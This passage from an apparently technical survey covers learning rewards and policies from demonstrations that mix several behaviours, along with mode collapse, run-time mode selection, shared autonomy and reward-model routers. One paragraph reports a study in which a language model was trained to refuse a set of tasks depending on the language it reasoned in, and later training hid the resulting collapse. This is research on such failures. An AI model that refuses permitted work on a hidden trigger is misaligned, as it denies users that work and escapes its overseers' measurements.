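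DMSRD also learns rewards and, like REPRESENT, splits them into a shared task reward and a strategy reward. If strategy j has weight w_j in a demonstration, training pushes the exponential of the demonstration's total reward under j towards w_j times the value for a pure demonstration of j. A demonstration that mixes two strategies equally should therefore score ln 2, or about 0.69, lower under each strategy than a pure demonstration of it. This is a modelling choice, since averaging two movements equally doesn't by itself make the result half as probable under either strategy.

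The main test used ten simulated behaviours for each of two tasks, balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. The baselines were a separate AIRL model for each demonstration and MSRD, an earlier method that needs strategy labels.

| Method | Pendulum: return | Pendulum: divergence | Lander: return | Lander: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AIRL models | −172.7 | 4.08 | −11,546 | 71.4 |
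| MSRD | −166.4 | 7.67 | −9,895 | 70.9 |
| DMSRD | −38.5 | 4.01 | −2,406 | 79.9 |

DMSRD's returns are 77% and 76% better than those of the best alternative, although the difference from MSRD on the lander was not significant. The last column shows that DMSRD did not imitate the individual landing styles any more closely.

Jayanthi and colleagues also report that the demonstrations' log-likelihood improved by 43% on the pendulum and 40% on the lander. The pendulum figure is doubtful, partly because the difference from separate AIRL models was not significant. The paper also gives −11,546.0 as both AIRL's log-likelihood on the pendulum and its return on the lander, so one of the two may be a copying error.

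In a larger test, DMSRD received five base demonstrations followed by 95 random mixtures of them. It stored five strategies in one trial and nine in the other, rather than one for each of the 100 demonstrations. The test suits the method, because the later demonstrations really were mixtures of the first five. The paper acknowledges that if the first users are all alike, the shared task reward may absorb their common habits.

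### One network with a latent code

*Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues, 2017) and *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) both build the second layout by extending GAIL. The policy becomes π(a | s, m), where m is the code. InfoGAIL draws m at the start of each training episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends.

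Nothing in plain GAIL makes the policy use this extra input, because a policy that ignores m can still produce convincing behaviour. Both methods therefore add the code-guessing network described earlier, called the recogniser here. With D again the estimated probability that a pair came from a demonstrator, InfoGAIL looks for the policy π and recogniser P that minimise, against the discriminator D that maximises,

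E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] + E_demo[log D(s, a)] − λ L − λ_H H(π),

where L = E[log P(m | s, a)] + H(m).

The first two terms reward imitation, and the last rewards randomness in the policy's actions. L is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and behaviour, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. With two equally likely codes, L is 0 if the recogniser can only guess and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it is always right. The theory uses whole trajectories, but Li and colleagues apply the recogniser to single pairs to save computation.

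Hausman and colleagues tested the effect of removing the recogniser. They trained a two-legged robot on a mixture of running forwards, running backwards and jumping. Without the recogniser, the robot jumped whatever the code. With it, each code produced a different one of the three behaviours, and the robot performed them nearly as well as the original policies did. A simulated humanoid only balanced without the recogniser. With it, the humanoid also ran forwards well, but backwards poorly.

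Li and colleagues tested InfoGAIL on camera images from a racing simulator, using 80 recordings of a person overtaking another car on the left or the right. InfoGAIL learned one code for each side, and its recogniser assigned 81.9% of the person's state-action pairs to the correct side, compared with 55.4% for K-means and 90.8% for a supervised neural network. Plain GAIL passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. Its discriminator scores each state-action pair separately, so the policy could match many pairs from both manoeuvres without completing a left pass.

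### Why modes still vanish or merge

The recogniser makes the codes produce different behaviours, but it doesn't make those behaviours match the modes in the data. When Hausman and colleagues gave a robot arm two codes and demonstrations of one consistent way to reach one target, the arm learned two different routes to it. An extra route can be useful, but the demonstrations contained only one. Two codes could likewise produce two variants of one mode and leave another mode out.

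A policy also learns only from the situations it reaches. If the car never overtakes on the left in training, neither the policy nor the recogniser can learn from the policy doing so. The discriminator may score left passes highly, but the policy can't benefit until it happens to make one. Mone and colleagues point out that a missed mode also weakens the clustering, because the recogniser learns from the policy's own behaviour.

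Wrong mixing weights can force modes to merge. InfoGAIL assumes that the weights are known, and its overtaking test used equal ones. Suppose 80% of demonstrations pass on the right and 20% on the left, but the system draws two codes equally often. If one code always passes on the right and the other always on the left, half of the passes are on the left, which is too many. An ideal discriminator then gives D = 0.8/1.3 = 0.62 for right passes and 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 for left passes. With the imitation reward −log(1 − D), the reward per step is 0.96 on the right and 0.34 on the left, which pushes the left code toward passing on the right. If it does so 60% of the time, the overall shares match the demonstrations, but the code no longer represents a single mode.

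*Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu et al., 2023) addresses this by learning the distribution of codes together with the policy. It also uses a small number of labelled demonstrations to tie codes to known modes. For unlabelled demonstrations, it adds a term that favours confident code predictions while keeping the overall share of each code near an estimate. These additions make the method suitable for unbalanced data, but it is no longer fully unsupervised.

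A continuous code avoids having to choose the number of modes, but it may miss some of them. In experiments by Hausman and colleagues with four targets, a policy whose code had four fixed values reached all four, while one with a continuous code reached only two. They recommend watching the recogniser's loss during training, because a high or rising loss suggests that different codes are producing the same behaviour. An engineer can respond by increasing λ, or by adding noise to the discriminator's inputs so that the imitation reward counts for less. However, a larger λ also increases the penalty on behaviour that several modes share.

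### Recognising experts by whole trajectories

Experts can also differ in what they avoid. A truck needs more distance from the vehicle in front than a car does, even if both drivers want to arrive quickly. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the reward is known and learns a separate constraint for each type of expert. Its method, MMICRL, trains one policy with a latent code for the expert's type.

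The recogniser in InfoGAIL looks at one state-action pair at a time, and many pairs look the same for a car and a truck. MMICRL instead fits a density model p(s, a | m), which estimates how often type m visits each state and takes each action there. With equal prior weights, the probability that a trajectory ξ came from type m is

P(m | ξ) = Π p(s, a | m) / Σ Π p(s, a | k),

with the products over the steps of ξ and the sum over all types k. Small differences add up. If every step favours the truck by only 1.05 to 1, 100 steps favour it by about 130 to 1. The formula treats the steps as independent, so it will often be overconfident, but MMICRL only uses it to choose the most probable type.

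Each round of training has four steps. First, the policy generates trajectories for each type, and the density model learns from them. The density model then sorts the real demonstrations by type. Next, each type's constraint learns to distinguish that type's demonstrations from the policy's trajectories. The constraint assigns every state and action a probability that the action is permitted. Finally, the policy learns to earn reward within the constraints.

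To keep the types distinct, the policy also receives a bonus for resembling a few typical points of its own type and not those of the others. Qiao and colleagues found that this worked better than rewarding log P(m | ξ) directly, because log P(m | ξ) can impose very large penalties while the density model is still inaccurate. When they randomly mislabelled 20% of the demonstrations in the first round, training still recovered the different constraints.

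They justify the density model with the theorem by Syed and colleagues that an occupancy measure belongs to exactly one stationary policy, so two types with different policies must produce different densities. But the theorem doesn't show how to divide a pool of demonstrations, because the pooled occupancy measure also belongs to a single policy. The division must instead rely on the fact that each trajectory comes from one demonstrator. It also depends on the policy, as in InfoGAIL, because the density model learns from the policy's own trajectories.

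### Policies with several peaks and no labels

Some imitation methods represent several good actions without giving each mode a code. The simplest replaces the single bell curve over actions with several:

π(a | s) = Σ w_k(s) N(a; μ_k(s), σ_k(s)²), summed over components k.

At the obstacle, one component can steer left and another right. But component 1 may steer left here and right at the next obstacle, because the formula does not require a component to keep the same goal throughout. Always selecting component 1 therefore does not guarantee a consistent driving style.

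The fitting method matters when there are more modes than components. Suppose demonstrators go left, straight and right with probabilities of 49.5%, 1% and 49.5%, and a policy with one peak must approximate this:

| Candidate policy (left / straight / right) | KL(data ‖ policy) | KL(policy ‖ data) |
|---|---|---|
| 98% / 1% / 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| 25% / 50% / 25% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

Maximum likelihood minimises the first divergence, so it produces the policy that goes straight half the time and hits the obstacle. Minimising the second, called the reverse KL divergence, produces a policy that passes the obstacle on only one side. Freymuth and colleagues build on expected information maximisation (EIM), which fits a mixture by minimising the reverse KL divergence, so that each component can fit a different mode.

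EIM produces a policy but no reward. Freymuth and colleagues add one by repeatedly training a network to tell demonstrations from samples of the current model. The network's output estimates log(p/q), where p is the demonstrators' density and q the model's, so it is positive where the model visits too rarely. Adding up the outputs from each round gives one reward with many peaks. In a path-planning test, they learned the reward with a policy of ten components and then trained a new policy of 25 components on it. The new policy found efficient routes that the first had not used, whereas training on the reward from an adapted version of AIRL mostly reproduced the old routes.

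Diffusion policies can represent even more varied behaviour. A neural network starts with random numbers and corrects them step by step until they form an action or a short sequence of actions. Different starting numbers can lead to a left turn or a right turn. The policy imitates varied behaviour well without a fixed number of peaks, but it has no reward to inspect and no setting that reliably makes it keep left.

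Discrete Style Diffusion Policy, a 2025 method from Mone and colleagues, adds such a setting. It learns a set of discrete styles from parts of trajectories and gives the style to a diffusion policy as an input, but it still learns no reward. CoMI-IRL learns a reward for each behaviour, though its clustering scores don't measure how often a finished robot would succeed in each mode.

### Reward weights as an input

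For language models, the extra input can be the desired balance between several known rewards. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, train one system that accepts any set of weights α_m. The system, CLP, keeps several versions of some of the network's parameters, one for each reward. For a given request, it combines them into

θ = (1 − b) Σ α_m θ_m + b θ_ref,

where θ_m is the version for reward m, θ_ref comes from the original model, and b grows with the price of moving away from that model.

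In each training step, CLP draws a prompt and a random set of weights, builds θ, writes a response and scores it with Σ α_m r_m minus the KL penalty. It adjusts all the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Parameter merging also averages parameters, but it trains each model alone and never tests the combinations. Wang and colleagues show that methods that skip this joint training can fail when the best policies for each reward differ too much.

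Memory use depends on which parameters are copied. Wang and colleagues compared copying the whole network, only its attention layers (which relate the words of a text to one another), and only its final layer. The main tests used news summaries, with one reward that favours concise, factually supported text and two that tend to favour longer text. With two rewards, CLP offered a wide range of compromises and largely did better than parameter merging when it copied the whole network or only the attention layers. The summaries hardly responded to changes in the reward weights when only the final layer was copied, or when the weights were simply written into the prompt.

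CLP builds θ once and then runs a single model, which made it about twice as fast as a method that, like multi-objective decoding, combines the outputs of two models at every token.

Setting both weights to one half gives a policy for the averaged reward, not a mixture that follows each reward in half of its conversations. To get the mixture, a developer would pick one reward at random at the start of each conversation and set its weight to 1. But in the test with three rewards, separately trained models did better than CLP at these extreme settings. CLP is therefore more attractive for compromising between rewards than for keeping modes distinct.

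Other methods put the weights elsewhere in the network. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that *Panacea* (2024) inserts them into small add-on matrices. HoE (2025) uses routers to select and combine modules trained for different preferences. The 2026 paper adapts the same idea to let a user set how cautious the model should be. All of these methods need someone to supply the rewards, so none of them discovers modes in unlabelled data.

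### How to measure a lost mode

A policy's average return can rise when it loses a mode, because the lost mode may be the hardest one. Suppose demonstrators use four routes, A to D, in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of episodes. The next table compares four hypothetical policies.

| Policy | Average success | Normalised entropy | Distance from the data's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shares as the data, 80% success on each route | 80% | 0.92 | 0 |
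| Only route A, 95% success | 95% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Each route equally often, 80% success on each | 80% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Same shares as the data, 90% success on A to C, 0% on D | 81% | 0.92 | 0 |

The entropy is −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the share of episodes in which an observer or classifier recognises route k. Dividing by log 4 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. It shows that the second policy, which has the best average, uses the routes unevenly. However, entropy is highest when a policy uses all routes equally, even if the data do not. The last column therefore compares the policy with the data, using half the sum of the absolute differences between their route shares. Neither measure shows that the fourth policy always fails on route D, so success on each route has to be reported separately.

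Entropy can also be misleading if episodes start in different places. A robot that always goes left from one starting point and always right from another has high overall entropy, even though it shows only one behaviour from each point. The evaluator should therefore compute the entropy for each starting point and then average the results. For a policy with a latent code, the evaluator should also check each code separately, because two codes can each switch between modes while the overall share of each mode remains correct.

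One MMICRL experiment used two types of simulated walking robot, one moving forwards and one moving backwards, with opposite forbidden areas. The rewards below include only what a robot earned before it broke its constraint. The averages are calculated from the two published values.

| Method | Reward, type 1 | Reward, type 2 | Average | Violations, type 1 | Violations, type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
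| One constraint for everyone (MEICRL) | 26 | 73 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| InfoGAIL with constraints | 22 | 1,580 | 801 | 100% | 0% |
| MMICRL with the log-probability bonus | 902 | 512 | 707 | 52% | 50% |
| MMICRL | 898 | 1,530 | 1,214 | 31% | 25% |

InfoGAIL had a higher average reward than MMICRL with the simpler bonus and a similar average violation rate, but its first type broke the constraint in every run and earned almost nothing. Only the two versions of MMICRL earned a substantial reward for both types. The full version had fewer violations, although it still broke the constraints in more than a quarter of runs on average. Each result comes from only three training runs, and the two modes, forwards and backwards, are easy to tell apart.

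A system can also lose a mode after it has learned all of them. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) trained a language model to behave in two ways. When it reasoned in English, it answered one set of tasks correctly and refused a second set. When it reasoned in Chinese, it refused the first set. The experimenters then used reinforcement learning on the second set alone, without rewarding either language. Scores on the second set improved and did not reveal that performance on the first set had collapsed. It collapsed because training had favoured the mode that reasons in Chinese.

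Testing a rare mode by sampling takes many episodes. A policy that uses a mode 2% of the time has a 13% chance of never using it in 100 episodes, and a 5% chance in 150. If the policy takes a code for that mode as input, an engineer can select the mode directly and test it as often as necessary. With a diffusion policy that has no such input, the engineer has to keep sampling until the mode appears.

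## Choosing a mode at run time

A policy with a latent code can follow any of its modes, but something has to set the code each time the system starts work. The user can name a mode, the system can draw one at random or infer it from the user's behaviour, or a trained router can choose one based on the context. The system can also leave the mode open and take an action that is acceptable under every mode, or it can ask the user.

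### One decision under several rules

Suppose a person wants either A or B, and the machine assigns A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. Acting for the right mode gives a reward of 10, acting for the wrong one gives −20, and a cautious action gives 4 in both cases. The machine can also ask a question that reveals which one the person wants, but asking reduces the reward by 1.

| Rule | Calculation | Expected reward | Worst case |
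|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likelier mode | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 | −20 |
| Draw a mode at random | 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × (−8) | −4.4 | −20 |
| Act cautiously | 4 in both cases | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then act | 10 − 1 | 9 | 9 |

Drawing a mode does worst because it acts for B 40% of the time, and acting for B has an expected reward of −8. The drawn mode matches the person's aim in only 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²).

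If A has probability p, acting for A earns 30p − 20 on average. This exceeds the 4 from caution only when p is above 0.8, and the 9 from asking only when p is above about 0.97. A machine that is 90% sure of A should therefore still ask. These thresholds depend on the penalty for a mistake. If acting for the wrong mode earned 0 instead of −20, acting for A would beat caution when p is above 0.4 and asking when p is above 0.9.

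To choose the action with the highest expected reward, the machine needs the rewards on a common scale, which cannot be determined from choices alone. A worst-case rule uses only how bad each outcome could be and ignores the probabilities. If the machine could not ask, it would act cautiously under this rule even if it were 99% sure of A, although acting for A would then earn 9.7 on average.

Drawing a mode at random, in proportion to the weights, is the right rule when the weights describe a population that the machine should reproduce. Suppose a developer tests a self-driving car in simulated traffic, and 60% of real drivers are timid and 40% aggressive. Always using the likelier mode would remove every aggressive driver from the test, and a cautious compromise might resemble no real driver. Drawing a mode for each simulated driver gives the correct shares, and no draw can be wrong because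 a simulated driver has no aim except the one drawn. A real passenger already has an aim, so if the machine doesn't know it, a draw can pick the wrong mode, with bad results.

### Naming a mode or drawing one

Letting the user choose the mode requires no inference, but the user has to understand the options. A short recording of each mode may be clearer than a label such as "relaxed" or "efficient", which is somebody's interpretation of the behaviour. The choice can also go out of date when the user's aim changes.

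Some goals are hard to name. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out that a person may want to put an object at any point on a table or cut a bite of food to any size. They also cite earlier studies suggesting that collaboration suffers when people have to state their goals.

The system can draw a mode using only the mixing weights and keep to it, but then it cannot correct a bad draw, even if the passenger objects. It would do better to treat the objection as evidence about the mode, but it would then be inferring the mode rather than just drawing one.

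### Inferring the mode from behaviour

The system infers the mode by applying the E-step formula to the person's actions so far. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' learner recognised a new driver's style in the same way. The payoffs determine how much evidence the system needs before it acts.

Suppose people with aim A turn left at a fork with probability 0.8, and people with aim B do so with probability 0.4. A left turn then doubles the odds that a driver has aim A rather than B, and a right turn divides those odds by three. The table shows one driver's progress through seven forks, using the payoffs from the decision above.

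| Observed turn | Probability of A | Expected reward of acting for A | Probability of A if each turn counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.60 | −2.0 | 0.60 |
| Left | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.86 |
| Left | 0.86 | 5.7 | 0.96 |
| Right | 0.67 | 0.0 | 0.73 |
| Left | 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.91 |
| Left | 0.89 | 6.7 | 0.98 |
| Left | 0.94 | 8.2 | 0.99 |
| Left | 0.97 | 9.1 | 0.999 |

Acting for A becomes better than asking only after the seventh turn. This example doesn't penalize watching, but a person may mind having to drive through seven forks before getting any help.

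The last column shows overconfident likelihoods. A system that reads a joystick twice for every decision the user makes might count each decision twice, so a left turn multiplies the odds by four. After one turn, it gives A a probability of 0.86 and calculates that acting for A will earn 5.7 on average. The correct probability is 0.75, so acting for A will earn only 2.5 on average, less than caution would. After the fifth turn, it calculates no benefit from asking, although A is wrong in one case out of nine.

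Setting β too high in the Boltzmann model has a similar effect. One remedy is to raise each likelihood to a power below 1. A power of one half exactly corrects the double counting here. In practice, a developer would choose the power using recordings of people with known aims, so that, for example, aims to which the system assigns a 90% probability are correct about 90% of the time.

A person may also have an aim that the learner never found. Suppose somebody with a third aim turns right at every fork. After four right turns, a system that includes only A and B gives B a probability of 98%. Acting for B then has an expected value of 9.5, compared with 9 for asking, so the system acts. The probabilities of A and B always add up to one, so a high probability for B means only that B fits the person's behaviour better than A does.

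Adding a mode for "none of these" changes the decision. Suppose this mode starts with a probability of 5%, leaving 57% for A and 38% for B. It can have any probability of turning left, as a new mode can in a Dirichlet process. After the same four right turns, B has a probability of 82% and "none of these" has 17%. If acting for B earns −20 when B is wrong, its expected reward is now 4.6, so asking is much better. By the tenth right turn, "none of these" is the most likely mode, at 66%. The question must then include an option besides A and B, or the person cannot give a true answer.

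The same update works when a person is described by continuous variables, such as the user codes in variational preference learning. If the person's aim can switch during an episode, the update must also include a probability of switching, or old evidence will outweigh evidence of a recent change.

### Helping before the goal is clear

In shared control, a person steers a robot and the robot adds movements to help. Most systems before 2017 first predicted the person's goal and helped only once confidence in that prediction was high enough. In an experiment by Javdani and colleagues, people used a robot arm to pick up food. On average, a system of this kind helped only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds to first reach the required confidence.

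The robot can often help sooner. If three pieces of food lie close together on a plate, moving the fork towards the plate and pointing it downwards is useful whichever piece the person wants. Javdani and colleagues therefore choose the robot's action by its expected cost over all goals. Let u be the person's joystick input in state x, and let Q_g(x, u, a) be the total remaining cost if the goal is g and the robot adds action a. The robot looks for the action with the lowest value of

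Σ P(g) Q_g(x, u, a), summed over goals g.

In practice, the robot moves in the direction that reduces this sum fastest. Each goal pulls on the arm in proportion to its probability. When the arm is midway between two equally likely goals, the pulls cancel and the person has to make the first move. When both goals lie ahead, the pulls add up, so the robot helps even though it has not identified the right goal.

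This differs from blending, which Javdani and colleagues used for comparison. Blending combines the person's command with the robot's preferred movement for a single predicted goal. It never evaluates the combined movement, which can fail badly even if either part would have succeeded alone. For example, averaging two steering angles can send a car into an obstacle.

The system updates P(g) using only the person's joystick inputs. A history-dependent mixture of policies infers its mode from the machine's own actions, but doing so here would create a feedback loop. The robot would move towards the most probable goal, that movement would count as evidence for the goal, and the goal's probability would keep rising without any new information from the person.

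One goal can also have several targets, such as 16 ways to grasp the same ball. The system sets the goal's cost to that of its lowest-cost target, so it may still be uncertain about what the person wants, but it never needs to find out which grasp they had in mind. This method also works well when one aim has several solutions, such as the two elbow positions of the reaching arm.

### Why this method never asks

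The formula assumes that the robot will know the goal at the next step. This shortcut, called hindsight optimisation, makes the calculation fast enough to run 50 times a second, but it also removes any reason to ask what the goal is. If the machine in the worked decision could wait for one step, hindsight optimisation would value asking at 9 and waiting at 10, because it assumes that the machine will know the goal after waiting, without having to ask.

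Waiting may be worth much less. If the person's next action is one of the turns in the table, the probability of A will be 0.75 after a left turn and 0.33 after a right turn. If the system doesn't ask a question, caution is still the best choice in both cases, so waiting is worth 4. The shortcut suits a joystick better because the person sends new commands constantly, and the commands differ most when the goals require different movements. Javdani and colleagues also cite evidence that people get frustrated when a system keeps questioning them.

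In their first user study, ten people with experience in robotics grasped a canteen, a block and a cup with each method. With the new method, in which the robot helped with all the goals at once, they were significantly faster and used the joystick significantly less, but they felt significantly less in control. One participant disliked the feeling that the robot "has a mind of its own". On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new method), the average rating was 2.9, which was not significantly different from neutral.

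The recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some participants let the robot do most of the work and corrected it only when necessary. Others, who preferred blending, often pushed against the robot. They may have wanted to reach the object by a different path, which the robot's simple cost function did not account for. A system can therefore infer the right goal and still annoy the user because it has the wrong model of how the user wants to reach it.

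The food task was harder because the joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. One of the 23 people recruited could not complete it. The others picked up the intended piece significantly more often with the new method than with no help or with blending, though the difference from blending was barely significant. They also preferred the new method to blending. In a third study, where a person and a robot worked on gift boxes together, people spent less time idle or colliding with the robot when it used the new method. Results for total working time were mixed, because a robot that commits to one predicted goal can use a better motion planner.

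All of these studies assume that the person has one fixed goal from a known list and ignores what the robot might do. People who let the robot do most of the work were clearly taking its behaviour into account, so the model may have given their small corrections too much weight as evidence of their goal.

### Keeping options open

Moving towards several objects keeps every choice available, but many actions cannot be undone. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study what a machine should do when two sources of information about a person's reward conflict. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake, so at least one source, her words or her choices, is misleading. She may have named toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation.

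Multiplying the two likelihoods, as Bayes' rule normally requires, can produce an arbitrary answer when the two sources strongly favour different rewards. Every possible reward is then very unlikely under at least one source, and the answer comes from rescaling these tiny numbers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead want the machine to become less certain about the reward, so that it earns what reward it can, learns more about the true reward, and avoids destroying options it may need later.

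They measure the damage done by an action a in state s as

Impact(s, a) = E[max(Q_r(s, wait) − Q_r(s, a), 0)], averaged over the possible rewards r.

Q_r is now the total future reward under r, so the impact counts only the rewards that become harder to achieve. The machine takes the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) − λ Impact(s, a), where λ is the weight on keeping options open. Earlier methods subtracted the impact from the reward during planning, which discouraged any plan with a large effect. Subtracting it only when choosing an action lets the machine start such a plan and stop before the step that closes off an option.

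The test is a small grid world with a kitchen. The robot can turn flour into dough, and dough into cake or toast. It can also turn flour directly into pasta. None of these steps can be undone. If one source rewards only cake and the other only toast, the robot should make dough, which both dishes need, and then stop.

A simplified calculation shows why the robot stops. Suppose a finished dish earns 1 point if Alice wanted it, cake and toast are equally likely, and waiting one step reduces later rewards by 2%. Once the dough is ready, baking a cake has an expected reward of 0.50, compared with 0.49 for waiting a step and then baking. But baking destroys the chance to make toast, so it has an impact of 0.49. With λ = 1, baking scores 0.50 − 0.49 = 0.01 and waiting scores 0.49, so the robot waits. If λ were below about 0.02, it would bake at once.

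### Combining the sources

The method still needs a distribution over possible rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues build one with Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD). MIRD draws a random share b, simulates trajectories of which a share b follow the first reward and the rest follow the second, and uses IRL to fit a single reward to all of them. Repeating this with new values of b gives a range of rewards between the two sources. A single reward fitted to mixed behaviour normally hides the disagreement between the sources, but the range of fitted rewards represents it.

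They prove that, under the true reward, a policy trained on any reward in this distribution does at least as well as the worse of the two original policies. This is the best possible guarantee for following a single reward from such a distribution, but it can be weak. If one original policy would get a reward of 10 and the other −20, the guarantee is only −20. In the kitchen, the protection comes mainly from stopping after the dough.

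MIRD can also be too narrow. In another version of the kitchen, the first source gives a reward of 3 for cake and nothing for toast, the second gives 3 for toast and nothing for cake, and both give 1 for pasta. Every simulated trajectory ends with cake or toast, so MIRD makes dough and loses the chance to make pasta. But each source might be wrong about the dish it rewards most, and if neither cake nor toast is worth anything, pasta is best.

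A variant, MIRD-IF, covers this case by taking each dish's weight independently from one source or the other. One of the four combinations gives 0 to both cake and toast, so the robot keeps the flour. However, the robot does less useful work when the two sources have correctly ruled out pasta. The two rewards alone do not determine which behaviour is right.

In a third test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the size of the reward for cake and the value of λ. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the larger reward for toast was least likely to overwhelm the smaller one for cake, though the agent sometimes did nothing instead of making dough. The evidence comes only from this small kitchen, with rewards mostly written by hand. The method would need a lot of computation in realistic tasks because every sampled reward requires a full run of IRL.

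### When to ask

Keeping options open is useful only if more information is coming. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant that has to book one of four flights for Alice: $1 and nine hours, $2 and five hours, $6 and two hours, or $9 and one hour. She says she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she usually took cheaper ones. The reward inferred from her statement gives time nine times as much weight as money, and the reward inferred from her past choices does the reverse. The one-hour flight is best under the first reward, and the $1 flight is best under the second.

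Averaging the two rewards would select the five-hour flight, which is not the top choice under either one. Alice may want that flight, but we can't tell that from the two sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the assistant should allow that she might want any of the four flights, and check with her before booking. Asking "Would you pay $4 more to save three hours?" would show which of the two middle flights she prefers. The paper does not test a system that asks such questions.

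Asking fails if the answer is unreliable. In the worked decision, suppose the person's answer is correct with probability q. If the answer is "A", the machine can act for A. If it is "B", the machine can act for B or, if q is too low, use caution instead. The question is worth asking only when q is above about 0.80. With q = 0.9, asking earns 6 on average, which is better than caution but well below the 9 from a perfect answer. A perfect answer would be worth asking for as long as asking reduced the reward by less than 6.

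The value of a question also depends on how long the answer stays useful. If one person faces the same decision ten times with a stable aim, asking once gives a total of 99, compared with 40 for acting cautiously. If a different member of the household faces the decision each time, the machine has to ask every time, and the total is 90.

### Routers that choose by context

A router is a neural network that assigns weights to several reward functions according to the input. It can do this without asking or watching the user first, but the context has to contain a clue to what the user wants. Two people who type the same request and have the same description on file will get the same weights, even if they want different things.

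*MiCRo* trains its router in two stages. The first stage fits the prompt-dependent mixture mentioned earlier, with an extra term that encourages even weights so that no reward function dominates the mixture. The second stage keeps the reward functions fixed and gives the router additional context, such as the user's instructions, demographic details or past interactions. From a small number of comparisons that include this context, the router learns which reward functions suit which context.

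The second stage uses Hedge, an algorithm that shifts weight towards whichever options have predicted well. If the router gives reward function k a weight of w_k, and that function gives the user's actual choice a probability of p_k, the new target weight is

w_k p_k^(1/τ) / Σ w_j p_j^(1/τ), summed over all reward functions j.

The router then learns to predict these targets from the prompt and the context. With τ = 1, the formula is the E step. A smaller τ gives the evidence more weight, and a larger τ gives it less. Suppose two reward functions have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the observed choice has a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.3 under the second. The first function's target weight is then 0.82 with τ = 1, 0.93 with τ = 0.5 and 0.72 with τ = 2. τ therefore controls the kind of overconfidence caused by counting each turn twice.

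*MiCRo* combines the predictions of all its reward functions with these weights. The paper reports that the full method predicts preferences as well as methods trained with detailed labels and methods that adapt to each user with test examples. However, a system that writes an answer also needs a way to act when the router gives two conflicting reward functions weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

### Selecting one reward model at a time

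A hard router selects a single reward model for each case. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, use one while training a language model. Their BayesianRouter chooses one of four existing reward models, which have different strengths, to judge each pair of responses. This takes less computation than running all four.

The router first uses 50,402 human-labelled comparisons to learn which reward model tends to be right on which kind of pair. During training, it keeps a normal distribution over a weight vector w_n for each model, which represents uncertainty about the model's usefulness and is initially centred on what the router learned from the human labels. For a pair with feature vector h, the router applies Thompson sampling by drawing one w_n for each model and using the model with the highest h · w_n. A model whose usefulness is uncertain will sometimes score highest,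 so the router uses it and learns more about it.

Random choice makes more sense here than in the worked decision because one bad label among thousands does little harm, and the result of each trial can improve later choices. A person who receives the wrong treatment in a single high-stakes decision does not benefit from later improvements.

Wu and Lu report better results with their method than with any of the four reward models alone. On AlpacaEval-2, which compares responses with those of the original language model, the trained model had a win rate of 63.2%, compared with 61.9% using the best single reward model and 58.4% choosing among the reward models at random. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 74.5% using the best single reward model.

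The router's advantage over the best single reward model was much smaller on unfamiliar data. Before any updates during training, the router picked a model that gave the correct label for 90.3% of pairs similar to its training data, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. On a different benchmark, the figures were 87.9% and 87.7%. Both tests included only pairs that at least one of the four models labelled correctly.

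Updating the router during training raised accuracy only from 87.9% to 88.2% in a test where the correct labels were known. This may be partly because the router counts a reward model as useful when its label leads to a low DPO loss, which happens when the language model already favours the chosen response. A reward model can therefore be rated useful for agreeing with the language model's existing preferences.

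BayesianRouter also assumes that each pair has one correct label. Its reward models differ in accuracy, so disagreement among them is a sign of error. If they represented different people's aims, none would be correct for everyone, and the router would have to choose among them based on who was asking.

### A blend is one reward

A soft router keeps all the reward functions and averages them. PrefMoE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, scores a trajectory σ as

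R(σ) = Σ g_k(σ) R_k(σ), summed over experts k.

The experts R_k are separate parts of a neural network, and their weights g_k(σ) add up to one. When a robot learns from this reward, the router computes the weights from a window of recent states and actions. The weighted sum of the experts' outputs is a single number for each trajectory, so an ordinary learning algorithm produces a single policy. Soft routing does not choose a mode, and a user cannot make the policy follow one particular expert.

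Weights that depend on the trajectory can turn a disagreement between two people into indifference. Suppose one expert likes the top shelf and another likes the bottom shelf. The router can give all the weight to the first expert when a banana is on the top shelf, and all the weight to the second when it is on the bottom shelf. Both trajectories then get a high score, which is correct if either shelf will do.

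*MiCRo* averages probabilities instead of rewards, which can change the prediction. Suppose one reward function scores response y₁ 4 points above y₂, the other scores it 4 points below, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Averaging the rewards gives a difference of 0.8 and predicts that 69% of people prefer y₁. Averaging the two predicted probabilities gives 60%, which is close to the true split. Either way, a system that writes the response with the higher score writes y₁ for everyone.

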